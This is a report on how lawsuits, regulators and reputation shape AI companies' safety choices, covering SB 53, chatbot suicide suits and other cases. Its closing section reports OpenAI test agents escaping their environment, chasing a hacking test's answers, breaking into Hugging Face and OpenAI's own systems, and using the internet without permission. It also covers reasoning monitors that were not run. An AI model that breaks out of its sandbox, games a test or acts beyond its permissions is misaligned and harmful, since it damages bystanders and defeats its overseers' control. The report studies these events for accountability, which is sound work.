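Altman's position is unusual because Florida is seeking to hold him personally liable. A chief executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to ask whether a product is ready than one whose company can treat a fine as a business expense.

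### What OpenAI gave up to restructure

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained more safety terms from OpenAI than any regulator had, without suing. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general oversee charities' assets. Because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, it needed both attorneys general not to oppose its plan to become a more conventional company.

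California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half, followed by concessions on safety, on the use of charitable assets and on staying in California. The main safety terms were these:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business.
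- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business.

The attorneys general had strong leverage over OpenAI. According to the Florida Attorney General, half of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its limit on investors' profits by early 2026. A long court battle with either state could therefore have put $20 billion at risk, well over a thousand times the Italian fine. OpenAI also couldn't appeal terms it had agreed to.

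The terms changed who can stop a release, which is a more fundamental change than adding a privacy notice, but someone still has to use that power. The nonprofit and the business share most of their directors, and the committee existed before the agreement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has delayed a model or would do so when a competitor is about to release one. About a year after California's Department of Justice announced that safety would come first, it sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by AI agents the company was testing.

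This kind of leverage is also hard to repeat. Google and Meta were never charities, so no attorney general can demand safety terms from them in exchange for approving a restructuring. OpenAI has completed its restructuring, which leaves the two states with whatever rights the agreement gave them.

### When a company's own framework becomes law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes AI companies' safety frameworks legally binding. Without such a law, a company that breaks its framework normally faces only some bad publicity. The law applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

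The company then has to follow what it wrote. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, failing to do so can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue under this section, though customers, competitors and campaign groups can complain to him.

Legislators weakened an earlier version of the bill to reduce opposition from industry groups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They also let companies keep their assessments of models used only internally out of public view, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

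According to *New Laws for AI Developers* (Hess, 2025), California's previous bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general sue a developer that endangered the public by failing to take reasonable care. Under SB 53, a company that carefully follows a weak framework faces no penalty over the framework.

Enforcing companies' own safety frameworks gives them a reason to make vaguer promises. If one lab promises to test every new model for 30 days, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both test for 20 days, only the first has broken the law. A company can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, the attorney general enforces the promises, but concern for reputation has to keep them strict, since customers and journalists may object to vaguer ones.

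### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said was its first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

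OpenAI said it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It argued that the safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

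This reply has two weak points. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, and The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already come top in public tests of autonomous work. Second, OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release if the wording was unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

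The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework might help the company less in court than it did in the press. SB 53 excuses a false statement about safety if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it makes no such exception for a company that breaks its own framework. A judge would still have to decide what the framework meant, and might give weight to OpenAI's own interpretation.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have acted publicly on the complaint since, and no company seems to have been penalised under SB 53 as of early December 2026. A penalty would be hard to miss, because the attorney general can obtain one only by suing. The California Attorney General did sue OpenAI in November, but the laws listed at the top of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil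 Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) are older ones on unfair competition and public nuisance. An unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so the suit could still involve SB 53.

OpenAI kept the model on the market, but the complaint made the company explain publicly how it interprets its own framework. That will make it harder for OpenAI to adopt a different interpretation for its next model.

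### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office wider powers than SB 53 gives California. The office's first known use of them was the set of information requests it sent in August 2026. A request can reveal a problem, and preparing the answer may lead a company to fix one, but the request itself does not require any change to a model.

European legislators were loosening other parts of the act at the time. In May 2026 they agreed to change how it applies, mostly for industrial AI and products that other laws already regulate, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models were not the main beneficiaries. Still, any company deciding how much to spend on compliance will have noticed that legislators can loosen a law before officials have enforced all of it.

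### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. No fine, lawsuit or boycott has made a leading lab withdraw its best products so quickly.

The order was legal enforcement in the broad sense, because it was binding and rested on a statute. In the narrower sense that people usually mean, an official finds that a company has broken a published rule, tells it what it did wrong and hears its answer, and a judge can overrule the official. Export controls, by contrast, let officials restrict a product because of what others might do with it, even if its maker has broken no rule. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the court review that ordinarily applies to government agencies.

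Discretion of this kind affects how much the power can improve safety. In a hypothetical example, an order would cost a lab $500 million, and a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of receiving one from 30 percent to 10 percent. The lab buys the safeguard because it reduces the expected loss from an order by $100 million. If officials instead consider only how capable the model is, or how well they get on with the company, the chance stays at 30 percent with or without the safeguard, and the lab would benefit more from spending the money on lobbyists.

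Anthropic had particular reason to wonder on what basis officials were acting. Judge Lin later found that the same government had punished the company that February for its speech, though her ruling did not cover the export order.

The case for emergency powers is that a regulator who needs three years to reach a final decision would act too late if a model could help someone attack a power grid next week. In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a parliamentary committee that the current route through the courts is not especially fast. Griffiths suggested a similar new power to order urgent interim action, with limits and safeguards.

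Italy's block shows that an emergency order can be quick and fairly predictable. The Garante acted within ten days, without a full hearing, but it published its conditions and a deadline less than two weeks later. OpenAI knew what it had to change, and other AI companies could check their own products against the same list. The dates of the American order don't show whether either of Anthropic's models became any safer between 12 June and 1 July.

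Other labs may still have learned from the case, since a company that has just watched a competitor lose two products is unlikely to regard a government request as optional. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order that June had called for companies to give the government early access to their top models voluntarily, and expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

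### Fines and orders against company revenue

The table shows the maximum fines for a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue, all from the services concerned.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act (10% of worldwide revenue) | $2 billion | 5 weeks |
| EU Digital Services Act (6%) | $1.2 billion | 3 weeks |
| GDPR (4%) | $800 million | 2 weeks |
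| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (3%) | $600 million | 11 days |
| SB 53 as first proposed | $10 million per violation | 4 to 5 hours |
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |

California would have to prove 600 violations to match the maximum penalty under the AI Act. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, even for the smallest company the law covers in full, with revenue just over $500 million.

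Fines are usually far below the maximum, and many go unpaid. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was reportedly about $3.7 billion, so it would have taken in the €15 million in about a day and a half. By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 online safety fines to 11 companies, totalling more than £7 million, but only two of the companies had paid, according to Griffiths. They paid £135,000, about 2 percent of the total. Most of the others are small sites based abroad, and Griffiths expects large technology companies to pay more reliably because Ofcom could seize their British assets. But large companies can also afford long appeals. In the same month as the Italian ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon.

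In these cases, orders and negotiated terms led to far more change than fines did. The block on ChatGPT, the Irish action against X and the restructuring talks all produced changes visible to outsiders. It is hard to identify anything OpenAI did because of the €15 million fine.

Comparing orders with fines is somewhat unfair to fines. The main purpose of fines is to make other companies more careful, and a case report can't show that effect. Regulators also tend to order things a company can deliver quickly, such as a notice, an age check or a filter. Orders would look less effective if regulators demanded months of extra safety testing. Companies also obey orders partly because they could face a large fine for refusing.

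The amount of money at stake doesn't explain the difference in Italy. OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the relevant period, which implies revenue of about €750,000. Losing a month of Italian sales must therefore have cost it much less than the fine would have. OpenAI probably worried more that other countries might copy a block that seemed to be working. Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations of ChatGPT that spring.

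## Cases of private lawsuits

People harmed by an AI system can sue the company without waiting for officials to act. Families have sued Character.AI since 2024 and OpenAI since 2025, and both companies changed their products for teenagers while the cases were pending. However, Moen (2026) reviewed court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026, and no such verdict seems to have followed by early December.

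### What a suit costs a company

If 30 families each won $10 million, a company would owe $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would bring in that much within six days, so damages on this scale would not ruin it.

Having to disclose documents can hurt a company more. Once a judge lets a case go ahead, each side can demand the other's records and question its witnesses under oath, a stage American lawyers call discovery. In the New York Times' copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI in late 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The Brockman diary that Florida drew on became public through Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. But courts often let companies keep such material confidential before trial, and if the case settles, the public may never see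 it.

The complaint is usually public from the start. In the two cases below, the complaint and the first big newspaper story appeared within about a day of each other, so we can't use the dates to separate the effects of the suit and the coverage. Early coverage also relies heavily on one side's allegations.

Insurers could also put pressure on AI companies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of the risk from AI agents sits in "silent coverage", older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers have begun to exclude it. Trout and colleagues want them to cover it explicitly instead, set prices partly by how a system performs in tests, and ask for a technical report on what went wrong before settling a major claim. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the proposal.

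Few insurers seem that demanding yet. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature controls on autonomous agents. The largest labs may also avoid insurers' terms. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to cover claims.

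### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with its characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its two founders. She also sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google had recently rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Garcia's suit was the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. She alleged that the app was a defective product and that its makers had been negligent and had broken Florida's law on unfair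 trade practices.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims and that an app is not a product. In May 2025 Conway dismissed Alphabet from the case, along with the claim of intentionally inflicting distress, but let the rest proceed. She held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned alleged defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

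The judge left open whether an LLM's output is speech. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", so she was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage. Courthouse News overstated the ruling by reporting that she had found the output was not speech.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, an account of the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. The First Amendment objection is strongest when a family blames what a character said, because courts have rejected suits that blamed songs for a listener's suicide. It is weaker when the family blames a missing age check, which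 a company can add without changing any conversation.

In the week Garcia sued, Character.AI announced stricter settings for minors and a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line. The lawsuit and the news story about it probably both contributed to these changes.

Character.AI made a larger change a year later, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. By then 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. One day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. To explain the change, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It had good reason not to credit the lawsuits, since the plaintiffs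 could have quoted any such admission.

The timing suggests that officials and the pending bill did more than the lawsuit to prompt the ban, because Character.AI kept open-ended chat for minors for five months after losing its main arguments in court. But the suit helped create the pressure from officials. Garcia (2025) cited her court filings when she testified to the Senate that September. Another parent, who had sued Character.AI anonymously, spoke publicly at the same hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The ban also cost the company fairly little business, since by its own count less than 10 percent of users gave an age under 18.

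In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle cases in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas (Axios, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Garcia's case formally ended on 15 October. According to Moen, the terms are not in the court record, so nobody outside the settlement knows what the companies paid or whether they promised further changes.

Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier. It partly blamed its legal costs, but Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without them. The company spent $75.8 million on computing and pay in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Eight months at its record monthly revenue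 of $5.3 million would have brought in only $42.4 million.

The ban on open-ended chat may not outlast the company's sale. State attorneys general have told the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with child safety and age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and on 26 August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had advised their son on how to kill himself, helped him write a note and discouraged him from turning to his family, as Arshad (2025) reported. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also alleged that OpenAI had technology that could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests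 for copyrighted material but not to stop conversations about self-harm.

The Raines already had the conversations, so they could make a detailed public case without discovery. OpenAI responded the same day, but other pressures soon followed.

| Date in 2025 | Pressure on OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | |
| 26 August | The Raines sue, and the New York Times tells their story | Admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and says parental controls are coming |
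| 2 September | | Promises the controls within a month |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to its board | |
| 11 September | The FTC demands information | |
| 16 September | Adam's father and Garcia testify in the Senate | Announces a system to predict users' ages |
| 29 September | | Launches parental controls |

The suit and the newspaper story almost certainly determined when OpenAI promised parental controls, but they may not be why it built them, because a company can't design such controls in a day. The letter from California and Delaware came too late to have prompted the promise, though it may have helped ensure that OpenAI kept it.

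Pressure from officials played a larger part in OpenAI's adoption of age prediction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, met Altman that September and thought OpenAI should verify ages, according to Insurance Journal. Bonta was also reviewing the company's restructuring, and he acknowledged that this gave OpenAI a reason beyond user safety to act. California's legislature had also just passed its companion chatbot bill. OpenAI followed through on this part of its announced response and began introducing age prediction in January 2026.

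These were changes to the product, but parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Age prediction doesn't require linked accounts, though it will misjudge some users' ages.

OpenAI contests the case. In November 2025 it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. During discovery, its lawyers also asked for a list of the people who had attended Adam's memorial. Such requests can make a suit painful to pursue, which may persuade other families to settle or never to sue.

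As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no verdict or settlement in Raine. Many other cases are further behind. In February a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, which lets one judge manage the preparations for all of them, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) counted five new private suits in two days that October. One was over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose father lives in Lebanon and is suing in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

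### Victims who never used the chatbot

Companies have the least reputational incentive to protect third parties, but third parties can sue. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, seven families of victims of a Canadian mass shooting sued OpenAI, alleging that it had decided not to warn the police about the shooter's violent conversations (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*).

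When the victim was not a customer, the family has a harder time proving that the AI company caused the harm, because another person chose to commit the crime. If one of these families wins, however, AI companies would have to count harm to outsiders as a cost even when their customers are satisfied.

### The money so far

The known payments for harm from chatbots are small. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, because the chatbot on its website had misdescribed the refund rules. The airline paid, not the company that made the technology. The Character.AI settlements may have been far larger, but their amounts are secret.

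Copyright suits have cost AI companies much more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. US copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim at least $750 per work without proving any loss, so damages add up quickly when a suit covers many works.

A legislature could do the same for safety. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, lets an injured person claim $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if that is greater. Families would still have to show an injury, but they could recover money even when their loss is hard to value.

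Social media companies are another comparison. PBS reported that Meta's settlement with US states over teenagers, worth about $17 billion, came five years after newspapers revealed what the company knew. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) argues that AI companies have fewer defences. Section 230, a US law, shields websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot writes its own answers.

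### What a family has to prove

A court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused this particular injury. Suppose that 100 people in a group of users would have died by suicide anyway, and that a chatbot raises the number to 150. It has caused 50 deaths. But if the families have only the statistics, each can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot made the difference, and all 150 lose. If the chatbot multiplies the risk by r, that chance is

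(r − 1) / r

and it passes one half only when the risk more than doubles. Conversations like Adam Raine's can get a family past this problem, because they show what the chatbot told one person. They help less when a product harms many people slightly, for example by making them lonelier.

Lawsuits can also reward companies for warning users about errors instead of fixing them. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge did so partly because OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

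The settlement adds to the uncertainty because it ended the case before a higher court could consider Conway's ruling. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but lawyers still study it, and Winston & Strawn, a large law firm, has written about what it means for product liability. A company that reads such advice may add age checks even without a binding precedent.

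### When it pays not to know

Legal discovery gives companies a reason not to create evidence. In a hypothetical example, a lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its product has a certain fault, and it can test for the fault for free. An unrepaired fault would have a 10 percent chance of leading to a successful lawsuit. The damages would be $100 million if the lab didn't know about the fault and $600 million if it knew and did nothing. Fixing the fault would cost $30 million. The lab's expected cost is therefore $2 million if it skips the test and $6 million if it runs the test and fixes any fault it finds.

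Without the test, the lab's expected bill is 20 percent of 10 percent of $100 million, or $2 million. If it runs the test and finds the fault, it should pay $30 million for the repair, because ignoring the result would cost $60 million on average. Its expected bill with the test is therefore 20 percent of $30 million, or $6 million. Skipping the test saves the lab $4 million on average.

The Canadian families' claim gives companies a similar reason not to monitor conversations. A company can be sued for failing to report what it saw, but it is harder to accuse of knowing about conversations it never reviewed. Current and former Meta employees told Congress in September 2025 that company lawyers had blocked or altered research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

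How often AI labs do this is unknown, and they sometimes publish damaging figures even while families are suing them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning. But a company may be more willing to release a percentage than an email in which an engineer asked for a delay.

The main reply is that the law can also penalise a lab for not testing. If courts punished the lab as harshly for skipping an obvious test as for ignoring its result, the lab's expected cost without the test would rise from $2 million to $12 million, and it would run the test. A legal duty to test would also work if the expected penalty for skipping the test exceeded $4 million. If rules settled in advance whether the model's developer or the firm using it must pay, each would have less reason to hope that the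 other is responsible.

Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, clearer liability and an anonymous database for voluntary reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. For air crashes, US law also keeps the official investigators' reports out of damages suits so that people can cooperate more freely. The same rule for AI would deprive families of some of their best evidence. Compulsory disclosure avoids this trade-off only if officials can tell when a company has left something out.

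### Harm that has not happened yet

Private lawsuits are a poor way to prevent a first catastrophe, because a plaintiff normally needs an injury that has happened or is about to happen. Some families ask for more than money, as in one suit described by Tech Justice Law that seeks a court order as well as damages. An order won by one family could protect millions of users, but it would probably address the kind of harm that family suffered, not the risk that a model might one day help someone make a weapon.

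The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a small accident shows that a far worse one could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the part of the risk that the company could never pay for. If an accident caused $10 million of harm, and the same failure had a 1 percent chance of causing $30 billion more than the company could pay, the court would add $300 million to the $10 million.

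Companies would then have a reason to fear near misses. But juries would have to rely on conflicting expert testimony to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. The added sum is also 30 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the harm will be constitutional. Legislators might have to write a special rule. They would need to strengthen disclosure duties at the same time, because larger punitive damages make internal warnings riskier to write down.

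Trout and colleagues think that ordinary insurance can't cover the worst AI risks either. They suggest special liability rules, government backstops and perhaps a mutual insurer owned by the labs. A mutual could improve safety before any disaster, because each lab would help pay for the others' accidents and would therefore want to inspect their safeguards.

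## The Hugging Face incident followed through press, regulators and court

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents were taking a difficult test of hacking skill and went looking for the answers. According to the California Attorney General, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

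Theory predicts that customers would put little pressure on OpenAI to prevent attacks on bystanders like Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, a more expensive step than any it took in earlier episodes of public backlash. Reporters, state and European officials, members of Congress and OpenAI's own researchers were pressing for answers or changes that summer. The order of events rules out some explanations of OpenAI's response.

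| Date in 2026 | Pressure from outside | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that unidentified AI agents attacked it | |
| 19–21 July | | Finds the agents, stops the tests and says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 24–29 July | Reuters reports that OpenAI took about a week to notice; experts ask whether it crossed its own red lines | Brings in outside reviewers and reports four more affected accounts |
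| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general write to Sam Altman | |
| By about 4 August | | Begins a two-week pause in some training |
| 7 August | | Slows work on Astra, its next model |
| Mid-August | | Reorganises its Preparedness team |
| Late August | California has announced an investigation; Alabama and the EU send formal demands | Publishes a technical report |
| Early September | Reuters reveals a second incident, on a German wiki | Promises a framework for disclosing incidents |
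| 10 September | | Tells an Australian agency about a breach in June |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister makes that breach public | |
| End of September | California serves a subpoena | |
| October | | Publishes further incidents |
| 16 November | California sues | Says the state has singled it out |

### The confession

OpenAI and its critics disagree about who noticed the attack first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security alert on 19 July that led staff to the agents. By this account, staff linked them to Hugging Face the next day and notified the company. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack by then, though Willison notes that it did not yet know which model had attacked it.

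On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the attack, and said it wanted to help defenders understand what such models could do. No American law required the announcement, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). But Hugging Face was already investigating in public and had reported the attack to the FBI, so OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway. The company would have looked much worse if someone else had revealed it.

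### The pause in training

OpenAI shut down the unreleased research model that had led the attack. It also stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use the internet, then restarted them one at a time under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

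The company gave two reasons: the attack, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework, which calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. Astra had not taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). 杨 wrote in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, for a Chinese financial news site, that Altman told reporters no single event had decided the matter and that several research findings had shown models misbehaving to varying degrees.

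The attorneys general probably did not cause OpenAI's pause. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' ability to carry out complex attacks until it could show that it could do so responsibly. Their letter is dated 3 August, four days before the news about Astra. The pause had lasted two weeks by 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August. A company is unlikely to halt some of its most valuable work within a day because of a letter, although OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated one like it since 21 July. OpenAI also did not do quite what the letter asked, since it tightened the conditions for cybersecurity research but did not promise to stop the tests.

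The harm to OpenAI itself explains the pause better. The agents had also broken into the company's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that can't trust its test environment has good reason to stop using it, even if no customer or official ever finds out. Researchers were also worried. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the attack had changed how the labs thought about building larger models safely.

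OpenAI would therefore probably have stopped the riskiest runs without outside pressure. It is harder to say whether it would have held back its largest run for as long. California's SB 53 now obliges it to follow its own framework, and the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models weeks earlier. OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay voluntarily, so it was at least thinking about how officials would react.

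The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI was releasing the model by 7 September, although its own researchers and outside experts had warned that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Later that month, OpenAI held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. By then the company was under investigation and had strong reason to look careful, but a working safety check could also have approved Astra and rejected the newer version.

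### Monitoring the tests that customers never see

OpenAI's most expensive lasting change may be to its monitoring. It already had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on the test that went wrong. It later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with access to tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the incident. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

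OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it checks. For $100 million of computing, monitoring would cost $20 million, which is 20 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The wish to avoid another break-in can explain that spending, as can fear of how customers, investors and courts would respond to a second attack, but fear of the penalty can't.

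OpenAI's strongest safeguards had previously protected its customers. When the company later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls switched on, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI had deliberately left those protections off in the original test to measure the most the models could do. Still, putting the strongest safeguards on customer products is roughly what one would expect if customers reward only the safety work they can see, since they don't choose a chatbot based on how its developer guards unreleased models.

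### The outside review and the Preparedness team

By 29 July OpenAI had asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved. Press criticism was probably a major reason. The attorneys general had not yet written, but Reuters had just reported that OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, and *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) had quoted outside experts.

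OpenAI set the terms of the review. It gave three researchers a few days at its offices and access to records from roughly the week of the attack. The review did not cover the separate break-in at OpenAI, which continued after that period. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR need the labs' goodwill to keep their access, so they have to consider how hard to push. Concern for its reputation led OpenAI to let outsiders in, but they had no right to see anything the company preferred to withhold.

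In mid-August, the press reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its duties among other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of that coverage, links the change to fears of weaker oversight as OpenAI prepared to go public. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

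None of the outside critics had asked for this reorganisation, so it is hard to credit or blame them for it. OpenAI was moving staff into security and alignment work at the time and planned to rewrite its framework, so the reorganisation may have been part of its response to the attack. It may also have removed the one group with a clear duty to object. Whether oversight got weaker depends largely on who can now stop a dangerous run. OpenAI said on 26 August that it was writing clearer rules about that, but outsiders would need to see the rules and some record of their use to judge.

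With only one case, nobody can know what OpenAI would have done in August without the letter, the press or the agents' break-in to its own systems. The incident shows that a leading lab can pause major training runs before any court orders it to, but not how often labs would do so. OpenAI's reaction may be unusual because Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it. OpenAI responded differently to two of its other incidents, where the victims were less vocal.

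### What OpenAI volunteered and what others found

OpenAI volunteered many details that made it look bad. It disclosed in its August report that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff on duty had decided not to stop the test. In late May, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for the kind of behaviour that led to the attack.

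By the time OpenAI published these facts, the attorneys general had told it to preserve its records and warned that courts could punish it if it didn't. A company that cared only about appearances would have left the facts out if it could, but OpenAI may have decided that they would come out anyway and that it was better to publish them itself.

OpenAI's openness also worked against it. The 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, based their letter on public sources, including OpenAI's own announcement, and quoted its admission that it had run the test without its usual filters. Other labs have probably noticed how quickly that admission was used as evidence. Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who later sued, is a Democrat, so OpenAI couldn't dismiss the matter as one party's campaign.

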